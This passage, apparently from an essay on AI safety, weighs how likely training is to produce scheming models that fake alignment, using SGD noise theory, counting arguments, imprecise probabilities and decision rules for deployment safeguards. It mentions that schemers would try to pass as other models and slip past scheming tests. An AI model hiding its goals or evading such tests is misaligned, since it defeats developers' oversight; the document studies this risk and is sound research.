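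Shrinking volumes do show how quickly training can overcome large numbers. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, which would make a schemer 2^100 times as likely under a uniform choice. If each step of gradient descent can cut the set of candidate goals in half, 100 steps' worth of preference for non-schemers would offset these odds. He suggests a very large training run might involve more than a million steps. On the quadratic loss above, seven steps shrink a region in a space of a hundred weights by a factor of 2^100.

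However, the halving lowers the odds of a schemer only if it eliminates a larger share of the schemers' goals than of the others. If each step eliminates half of both, the odds stay at 2^100 to 1. If each step eliminates half of the schemers' goals and none of the others, the odds are even after 100 steps and about a thousand to one against a schemer after 110. A slight preference is enough if it persists. Eliminating 1 percent of the schemers' goals at each step, and none of the others, makes the odds even after about 6,900 steps.

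If all the goals earn the same reward, the loss is flat in the directions that separate one goal from another, and distances in those directions don't shrink. Any preference for non-schemers then has to come from something else, and Carlsmith thinks it might come from the extra computation that scheming requires. His example makes an enormous ratio of goals much less daunting, but it doesn't show whether training favors non-schemers.

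### Training with noise

Noise can move a network between minima that gradient descent alone would never leave. In an idealized version of noisy training, each step is

w_new = w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) · ξ.

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, η is the step size, and ξ is fresh random noise that is independent and equally strong for every weight. The number T, called the temperature, controls how strong the noise is. If the steps are small and the loss rises steeply enough far from the minima, the distribution of the weights settles down to

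p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T).

This distribution is stationary, meaning that further training leaves it unchanged, because two flows of probability cancel everywhere. The gradient carries probability downhill at a rate of p∇L, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate of T∇p. The flows cancel when T∇p = −p∇L, and the solution is the formula above.

Regions with equal loss therefore get probability in proportion to their volume. If two valleys are equally deep and have the same shape, but one is twice as wide in each of ten directions, the wider one gets 1,024 times as much probability. The number of distinct goals in each valley makes no difference. (Some experiments suggest that real SGD also finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weights that produce them.)

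The noise determines which coordinates to use when measuring volume, so the dependence of volume on coordinates does not bring back the problem of the cube factory. The formula gives a density relative to ordinary volume in w because the noise is equally strong everywhere in w. If noise of constant strength acted on some other quantity u instead, the stationary distribution would be uniform in u wherever the loss was flat. Describing the same process in different coordinates changes the formula for the density without changing the probability of any set of networks.

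To apply this to the earlier example of time horizons, suppose that a network stores its horizon as a single number, that every horizon from 1 to 10,000 hours gives the same loss, and that noise pushes the stored number around equally strongly throughout its range. (I will call the horizon H here, since T is the temperature.)

| Stored number | Probability of a horizon over 100 hours |
|---|---|
| H | 99% |
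| log H | 50% |
| 1/H | 1% |

Uniform distributions gave the same three answers before. But each row now depends on a hypothesis about how the network stores its horizon and how noise affects it, and researchers could in principle test that hypothesis by examining networks.

Training also takes time to reach a stationary distribution. Noise has to carry the weights over the ridge between one valley and another, and in the idealized model the expected time for this grows in proportion to exp(h/T), where h is the ridge's height and T is the temperature. If h is 50 times T, this factor is about 5 × 10^21, so a run of a million steps would almost certainly end in the valley it first entered.

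### Does real SGD behave this way?

The noise in SGD comes from the random choice of training examples, so it need not be equally strong in every direction. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyzed SGD with a constant step size near a single minimum. They assumed that the noise is normally distributed, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic. The stationary distribution is then a bell curve whose covariance Σ satisfies

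ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) · C,

where A is the curvature of the loss, C the covariance of the noise from a single example, ε the step size and S the number of examples in a batch.

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the result agrees with the exponential formula, and the weights vary less in steep directions than in flat ones. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the weights vary equally in all directions, however steep the loss. The shape of the noise therefore matters as much as the shape of the loss. Mandt and colleagues also warned that their assumptions often fail early in training, while SGD is still moving toward a minimum. A network may well acquire one goal rather than another during this early period.

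Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied the noise in real networks. They wrote the stationary distribution as exp(−Φ/T) and proved, under some assumptions, that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In the image-recognition networks they tested, the noise was far from equal, with nearly all of it in between 0.3 and 2 percent of the available dimensions. They also trained a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, regular cycles in the weights where the idealized model predicts random jitter.

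A recent review of the field, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), supports this picture. It concludes that SGD often reaches a steady state in which probability keeps circulating, like water in a stirred cup. The noise tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest, which helps push networks out of narrow valleys. The review also reports a theoretical result that, for a common type of loss, the time SGD takes to escape depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the loss at the ridge to the loss in the valley, not on the ridge's height. The figure of 5 × 10^21 could therefore be far too high for real training.

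In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) trained a slimmed-down image classifier with 43,692 weights for a million steps under various settings. They tested a prediction from thermodynamics about how the spread of the final distribution changes with the step size and with weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small. The prediction held to within about 3 percent, which is strong evidence that real training can settle into an orderly distribution. But the theory behind the prediction replaces the loss with an unknown function like Φ, so we can't use it to work out which weights are probable.

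In some cases SGD may not spread out over the minima at all. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that only multiply matrices. When the training labels contained random errors, the stationary distribution for each feature the network learned was close to the exponential formula. When the labels were exact, the distribution collapsed to a single value, because once such a network fits every example perfectly, every batch has a gradient of zero and no noise is left to move the weights.

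The starting point can then have a permanent effect. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab − 1)²/2 fits perfectly whenever ab = 1. If the training steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant. Training that starts from a = 1 and b = 0 ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, while training that starts from a = 2 and b = 0 ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. The two networks perform identically in training, but anything that depends on a alone will differ between them. If a network's goal depended on something of this kind, the probabilities of different goals would come largely from the distribution of starting weights.

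### The distribution that training induces

Even without a good theory of SGD, we can define the distribution over goals that a training process induces. Let w₀ be the starting weights and r all the other random choices, such as the order of the data. Let F(w₀, r) be the final weights, and let g be a rule that assigns a goal to each setting of the weights. For any set A of goals,

P(A) = the probability that g(F(w₀, r)) is in A.

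Engineers choose the distributions of w₀ and r, and the training procedure determines F. Only g has to come from a theory of what goals are.

This distribution avoids the main problems with equal weights. If we split a goal into a thousand variants, the variants share its probability. If we describe time horizons by their logarithms, the probability of a horizon over 100 hours stays the same. An infinite goal space isn't a problem either, because the probabilities come from training runs rather than an even spread over goals. We still have to decide what counts as a goal, and networks without one need their own category. Making the list of goals longer doesn't change the probability of a schemer. A different rule g can change it, but only by classifying particular networks differently.

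Counting is legitimate when applied to random seeds. A program usually generates its random choices from a seed, a whole number fed into a random number generator. If every seed is equally likely and the seed determines everything else, the probability of a schemer is the share of seeds that lead to one. Engineers can build the process to choose seeds evenly, just as manufacturers can make fair dice. That is a good reason to give seeds equal weight, but it doesn't support giving equal weight to goals.

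The probability that a training process produces a schemer is a fact about that process. We can estimate it, but our estimate can be badly wrong. If developers train 100 networks and find no schemers, the true rate could easily be 1 percent. Even a rate of 3 percent would produce this result about one time in twenty.

Mistakes in classifying the networks could matter more than the small sample. Suppose a test for scheming is run on a very large number of networks and flags 3 percent overall, including 2 percent of the non-schemers. If the test catches half of all schemers, about 2 percent of the networks are schemers. If it catches a tenth of them, 12.5 percent of the networks are schemers. Since schemers try to look like other models, developers may not know how many the test misses.

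The distribution is also specific to one training process. Changing the data, the size of the network or the reward changes F and therefore the probability of a schemer. Developers can repeat small training runs many times but can rarely afford to repeat their largest ones, so they would need evidence about how that probability changes with network size.

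## Reasoning with many measures at once

Until developers can measure how often a training process produces each kind of goal, they have only candidate distributions. This may not matter if all the reasonable candidates support the same conclusion.

A credal set is a set of probability measures that together represent an uncertain state of opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, each of whose members has a precise probability for every claim. The lower probability of a claim A is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. In symbols, for a set of measures 𝒫,

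lower(A) = inf { p(A) : p in 𝒫 } and upper(A) = sup { p(A) : p in 𝒫 }.

The symbols "inf" and "sup" cover cases where the probabilities given by the measures in the set approach a limit without reaching it. The upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability that A is false. A conclusion is robust if it holds for every measure in the set.

Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3, while the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. But the probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, because every measure in the set that gives blue a lower probability gives yellow a higher one by the same amount. Separate intervals for blue and yellow would leave this out.

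In the example where a goal's time horizon T lies between 1 and 10,000 hours, the three uniform distributions gave a beyond-episode goal probabilities of 99, 50 and 1 percent. If these three measures make up the credal set, the interval is 1 to 99 percent, so it is not robust to say that the goal probably extends beyond the episode, or that it probably doesn't. It is robust to say that T has at least a 50 percent chance of being below 5,000 hours, because all three measures agree on this. But adding a fourth measure, uniform over T², would lower that minimum to 25 percent, so whether a conclusion is robust depends on which measures are in the set.

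### Do all reasonable measures agree?

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one defender of counting arguments accepted that counting always needs a measure, but claimed that AIs end up caring about things that differ from human values on every measure that seems reasonable or that anyone can define reasonably well. The defender also claimed that, on any reasonable account of what networks favor in training, the unwanted ways of generalizing from the training data vastly outweigh the wanted ones.

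Davis replied that this reasoning would rule out what deep learning already does well, an objection similar to Belrose and Pope's parody about memorization. For example, language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. If every reasonable measure implies that networks almost never generalize as intended, then the measures people call reasonable are poor guides to how networks generalize. Scheming is a partial exception, since a schemer would also appear to generalize as intended, but the claim about all reasonable measures covered much more than scheming.

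In the 2026 discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter called williawa similarly argued that we could spread our uncertainty over many different sample spaces, and that minds that value human happiness take up a large share in almost none of them. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and said it was open to the same objections.

The author's answer is right about the word "almost". To say that almost all measures agree, we need a measure over measures. Suppose, as an illustration, that the density over T is proportional to 1/T^a. Setting a to 0, 1 and 2 gives the three distributions in the time-horizon example, and for any other a the probability of a beyond-episode goal is

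P(T > 100) = 100^(1−a) / (1 + 100^(1−a)).

This is above 50 percent exactly when a is below 1. If we spread weight evenly over values of a from 0 to 2, half of these measures favor a beyond-episode goal. The share is three quarters if a runs from −2 to 2, and one quarter if it runs from 0 to 4.

Williawa had a better argument, which doesn't depend on "almost". To make friendly goals probable, we would have to build a lot of specific information about people into the measure, and nothing justifies doing so in advance. This is plausible for a network with random weights, but, as Gyges pointed out, developers train networks on data produced by people. Williawa allowed for the effect of training and gave the first figures that came to mind, in which a friendly goal is absurdly improbable for a random network, about 20 percent likely after the network has learned from a large body of text, and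 perhaps 50 percent likely after further training. Williawa concluded that we learn something from counting, but that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the distribution. On those figures, the measures' agreement about random networks has no effect on the probability of a friendly goal after training.

### Imperfect goals and scheming

Even if AI goals would probably differ from human values under every reasonable measure, a schemer might still be improbable. The table gives three invented measures over the goals a model might end up with.

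| Measure | Exactly the intended goal | Some other goal, without scheming | A schemer's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Second | 0.1% | 59.9% | 40% |
| Third | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The lower probability that the goal is not exactly the intended one is 99 percent, while the probability that the model is a schemer ranges from 1 to 95 percent. Learning for certain that the goal is not exactly the intended one would leave that range almost unchanged.

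The first conclusion is weak, so it holds for any measure that assigns zero probability to the exact intended goal. It is presumably also true of any two people's values. To conclude that the model will scheme, we must add the assumptions that its goal extends beyond the episode, that it cares about the goal enough, and that gaining power would serve the goal. Reasonable measures may assign different probabilities to each of these assumptions.

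*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines a similar step, from the claim that AIs will have alien motivations to the claim that they will take over the world. It questions whether what such an AI most wants would be worthless to people, given how much human material goes into its early training. It also compares alien motivations to image classifiers, which can be fooled by altered pictures that would not fool a person but may still be reliable enough for practical use. Still, it says that relying on alien motivations to keep an AI smarter than humans from seeking power is extremely dangerous. That judgement is about the stakes and doesn't require scheming to be probable.

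### Which measures belong in the set?

Including every measure avoids an arbitrary choice among them, but the resulting interval of probabilities is always 0 to 1. For any claim that could be true or false, some measure gives it a probability of nearly 0 and another gives it nearly 1.

Worse, evidence can't narrow the range. The standard way to update a credal set is to update each member by Bayes' rule. Suppose researchers find evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if a model is not a schemer. A member that started with a 50 percent probability of scheming falls to 0.1 percent, but one that started at 99.9999 percent falls only to 99.9 percent. The set has members as close to certainty as we like, so the upper probability stays at 1 however much evidence arrives. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

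The full set also includes measures on which seeing one outcome makes a different outcome more likely next time. Seamus Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) describes someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land either way but, after seeing it land heads, becomes nearly certain that the next toss will be tails. This breaks no law of probability. On a similar measure in our set, observing twenty harmless models would make it nearly certain that the next one is a schemer.

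We could leave out the extreme members. If the starting probabilities run only from 1 to 99 percent, the same evidence lowers the interval to 0.001 to 9 percent. If they run from 0.0001 to 99.9999 percent, the upper probability is still 99.9 percent after the evidence. So whether we should be worried depends on the limits we choose, and ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer one choice over another.

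This is awkward for people who adopted credal sets in order to believe only what their evidence supports. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses the view that the set should include every measure compatible with the evidence, a rule that tends to let in the extreme members. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma in which new evidence doesn't change the range of probabilities for people who follow this rule, and they can apparently avoid that only by excluding measures that the evidence doesn't rule out.

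Bradley argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of credal sets. He considers probabilities with two parameters. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n),

where γ is the probability before any tosses and λ determines how slowly it responds to evidence. If γ can be anything between 0 and 1 but λ is fixed, the interval starts at 0 to 1 and its width shrinks to λ/(λ + n). With λ at 2, it is down to 2 percent after 98 tosses. If λ can be as large as we like, the interval never shrinks. We can therefore be completely noncommittal about the starting probability and still learn, provided we are willing to say how fast.

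### Walley's bag of marbles

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a model of this kind in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). He imagined drawing marbles from a bag without knowing what colors it contains. He argued that we can't list the possible colors in advance, so our conclusions from the draws should not depend on which list we use.

Ordinary methods fail this test badly. A common one treats each category on the list as if we had already seen it once. Suppose developers train 20 models and find no schemers. If the categories are "schemer" and "not a schemer", the probability that the next model is a schemer is 1/22, or 4.5 percent. If the categories are instead the 1,000 goals from the earlier invented example, 997 of which are schemers' goals, the probability is 997/1,020, or 98 percent. When the list is long enough, finding no schemers among 20 models barely changes the probability.

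Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model replaces the single starting distribution with a set of them. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about the proportions of several categories, and we can specify one by the expected proportion t_j of each category and a number s that fixes its resistance to evidence. Walley kept s fixed and let the expected proportions take every possible value. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) describe the resulting starting point as almost vacuous. If n_j of N observations fall in category j, each member gives that category a probability of (n_j + s·t_j)/(N + s) for the next observation. Since t_j can be anything between 0 and 1,

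lower = n_j / (N + s) and upper = (n_j + s) / (N + s).

The parameter s acts like a number of extra observations whose categories we don't know. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, quotes an example in which six marbles drawn from a bag are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s set to 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8. Lee gets the same figures in a worked version.

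The interval for red stays the same if we divide red into crimson and scarlet, because the expected proportions of the two shades can still add up to anything between 0 and 1. Likewise, if we examine 20 models and find no schemers, the interval for scheming is 0 to 2/22, or about 9 percent, however we list the goals. "Wants paperclips and schemes", "wants staples and schemes" and "schemes" all have the same upper probability of 9 percent. The upper probability of scheming doesn't have to equal the sum of the upper probabilities of its versions, so listing more versions doesn't raise it.

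The drawback is that someone has to choose s. Walley suggested values of 1 or 2. The upper probability that the next model is a schemer is 5 percent with s at 1, 9 percent with s at 2, and 50 percent with s at 20. Even with s at 2, developers would need 198 models without a schemer to bring it down to 1 percent. The risk is also higher over a series of models. With s at 2, the upper probability that at least one of the next 20 is a schemer is 74 percent.

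The model also assumes that the observations are like independent draws from one bag with fixed proportions. Twenty AI models fine-tuned from a single base model may all have inherited their goals from it. They would then count more like one observation than twenty, and with N at 1 the interval is 0 to 67 percent. Including an AI model from a different training process would break the assumption that all the draws come from one bag.

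A still more serious assumption is that we can see the color of each marble. Suppose a test for scheming never flags a harmless model but misses one schemer in a thousand. Even with a test this good, belief inertia returns and the upper probability goes back to 100 percent. Some measures in the set start with almost all their probability on the view that practically every model is a schemer. With a perfect test, a single harmless model refutes that view. With an imperfect test, all 20 clean results could be misses. However unlikely that is, some measures give the view a high enough starting probability that it remains almost certain after those results.

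Developers could apply Walley's model to the test results instead. The probability that the test flags the next model is then between 0 and 9 percent. If the test catches half of all schemers, that suggests the probability of scheming is at most about 18 percent. The two calculations differ because one assumes ignorance about schemers and the other assumes ignorance about flags. So a credal set removes the dependence on how finely we divide the categories, but we still have to choose which quantity to assume ignorance about.

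### Should probabilities be precise?

Some philosophers think that rational people should never have imprecise probabilities, and one of their arguments appeals to bets. Williawa found it hard to make sense of refusing to give a probability for human survival, and imagined someone unaffected by the outcome being offered a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Williawa argued that anyone who would take the bet has an implied probability.

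But taking this bet shows only that the person thinks the chance of survival is above about one in a hundred billion. In reply, the post's author described being willing to bet at extreme odds but reluctant to bet near even odds. Someone with an interval of 1 to 99 percent would behave this way. They would buy a ticket with a one-dollar payout only for less than one cent, and sell it only for more than 99 cents.

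The argument is stronger if the person has to choose a side. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) answers in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the number someone would give under pressure need not be what they believe. His example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction, with an illustrative probability of 45 to 65 percent. Suppose an open letter in favor of a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. This small piece of evidence should tip you toward a pause if you had thought both answers exactly equally likely, but not if you had no idea how to weigh the considerations. Indecision and indifference therefore lead to different behavior, although a single forced choice can't reveal which one you have.

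DiGiovanni also rejects replacing an interval with its midpoint, because the result depends on when in the calculation we do so. Suppose that scheming requires two independent conditions, each with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. The probability of both is then between 1 and 81 percent, and the midpoint is 41 percent. If we instead take the midpoint for each condition first and then multiply, we get 25 percent. He accepts that the ends of an interval are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks choosing an interval is less arbitrary than choosing a point.

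The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) gave a more careful betting argument in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. Applied to scheming, it involves two bets.

- **Bet A** loses $10 if the model is a schemer and wins $15 if it isn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if the model is a schemer and loses $10 if it isn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. Bet A is favorable if the probability of a schemer is below 60 percent, and bet B is favorable if it is above 40 percent, so anyone with a precise probability will want at least one of them. Someone with an interval of 1 to 99 percent may turn down the first bet and then the second, despite knowing from the start that both would be offered. Elga thinks that turning down both is plainly irrational, and that no plausible rule for acting on imprecise probabilities forbids it.

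A natural reply is to evaluate whole plans. On every member of the credal set, taking both bets is better than taking neither, so the person should not plan to refuse both. Elga objects that once the person has refused the first bet, the second offers exactly what it would have offered alone, so it is hard to see why the person must now accept it. This objection has some force, but even if Elga is right that we should act on a single number, his argument doesn't determine which one, since precise probabilities of 1 percent and 99 percent both pass his test.

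Roger White's 2010 paper defends the principle of indifference against the cube factory and also objects to imprecision, using a case about a coin. In a version about scheming, a friend knows whether a model is a schemer and you have no idea, so your interval is 0 to 1. The friend writes "schemer" on one side of a fair coin and "not a schemer" on the other, with the true answer on heads, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "schemer" facing up.

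You now know that the model is a schemer if and only if the coin landed heads, so the two claims must have the same probability. A measure in your set that gave scheming a probability of x now gives heads a probability of x too, so your interval for heads has widened from exactly 1/2 before the toss to everything between 0 and 1. The same would have happened if the other side had landed up. White found it absurd that you should lose all confidence about a fair coin, and know in advance that you will.

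James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that the label is evidence about how the coin landed. Seeing "schemer" is good evidence of heads if most models are schemers, and of tails if hardly any are. You don't know which is the case, so you don't know which side the label supports. A member that moves toward heads on seeing one label also moves toward tails on seeing the other. The interval is the same after either label, so it hides this difference, which is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that intervals don't fully represent a person's beliefs.

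Joyce also argued that precise probabilities have odd results of their own. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and spread probability evenly over all possible biases. You are then committed to a probability of exactly 17/101 that fewer than 17 of the next 100 tosses land heads, which is slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Knowing nothing about the coin hardly seems to justify so specific an opinion. Similarly, if you spread probability evenly over the possible rates at which training produces schemers, you are committed to a probability of 17/101 that fewer than 17 of the next 100 models will be schemers.

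### Acting on a wide interval

We need a decision rule to get from a credal set to a choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that deploying a schemer would do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent 80 percent of that harm, but using them would have drawbacks equivalent to 50 units. If the probability of a schemer is p, the expected loss is 1,000p without safeguards and 50 + 200p with them. Someone with a precise probability should therefore use the safeguards if p is above 6.25 percent.

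The worst-case rule scores each option under the measure in the set that makes it look worst, then picks the option with the highest score. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds learning agents that plan in a closely related way. A second rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every measure in the set.

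| Probability of a schemer | Worst case without safeguards | Worst case with safeguards | Worst-case rule | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 99% | 990 | 248 | Safeguards | Either |
| 0% to 9% | 91 | 68 | Safeguards | Either |
| 0% to 1% | 10 | 52 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

The first interval comes from treating all beyond-episode goals in the time-horizon example as schemers' goals. The second comes from finding no schemers among 20 models, and the third from finding none among 198.

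The worst-case rule gives a definite answer in every row, but in this problem it uses only the upper probability. A lab with an interval of 1 to 99 percent would act as if scheming were 99 percent likely. The choice can also depend on a single member. If no member gives scheming a probability above 5 percent, a lab following the rule skips the safeguards, and adding one member at 7 percent reverses the decision. Anyone who uses this rule needs a good reason for including their most pessimistic measure.

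Maximality is less sensitive to any one measure in the set, but it often doesn't settle the choice. DiGiovanni regards it as a natural starting point and suggests choosing among the permitted options on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on a calculation of total consequences. A lab might buy the safeguards because it thinks it has no right to expose the public to a danger it can't assess. DiGiovanni points out that maximality still gives clear advice about everyday matters, since no plausible measure makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the sidewalk.

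The worst-case rule can explain a pattern of choices that no single probability can. Many people offered a prize for guessing the color of a marble from the urn with 30 red ones would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. Both choices follow from the worst-case rule, because the lower probabilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

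Neither rule protects against a risk that has the same probability under every distribution in the set. If every distribution gives scheming a probability of exactly 1 percent, both rules compare expected losses and would skip the safeguards, even if the harm from scheming would be irreversible. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) therefore combines two kinds of caution with separate settings, one for ignorance about the distribution and one for the worst outcomes under a given distribution. A lab that had trained thousands of models and measured the rate of scheming precisely would no longer need the first setting, but it would still have to choose the second.
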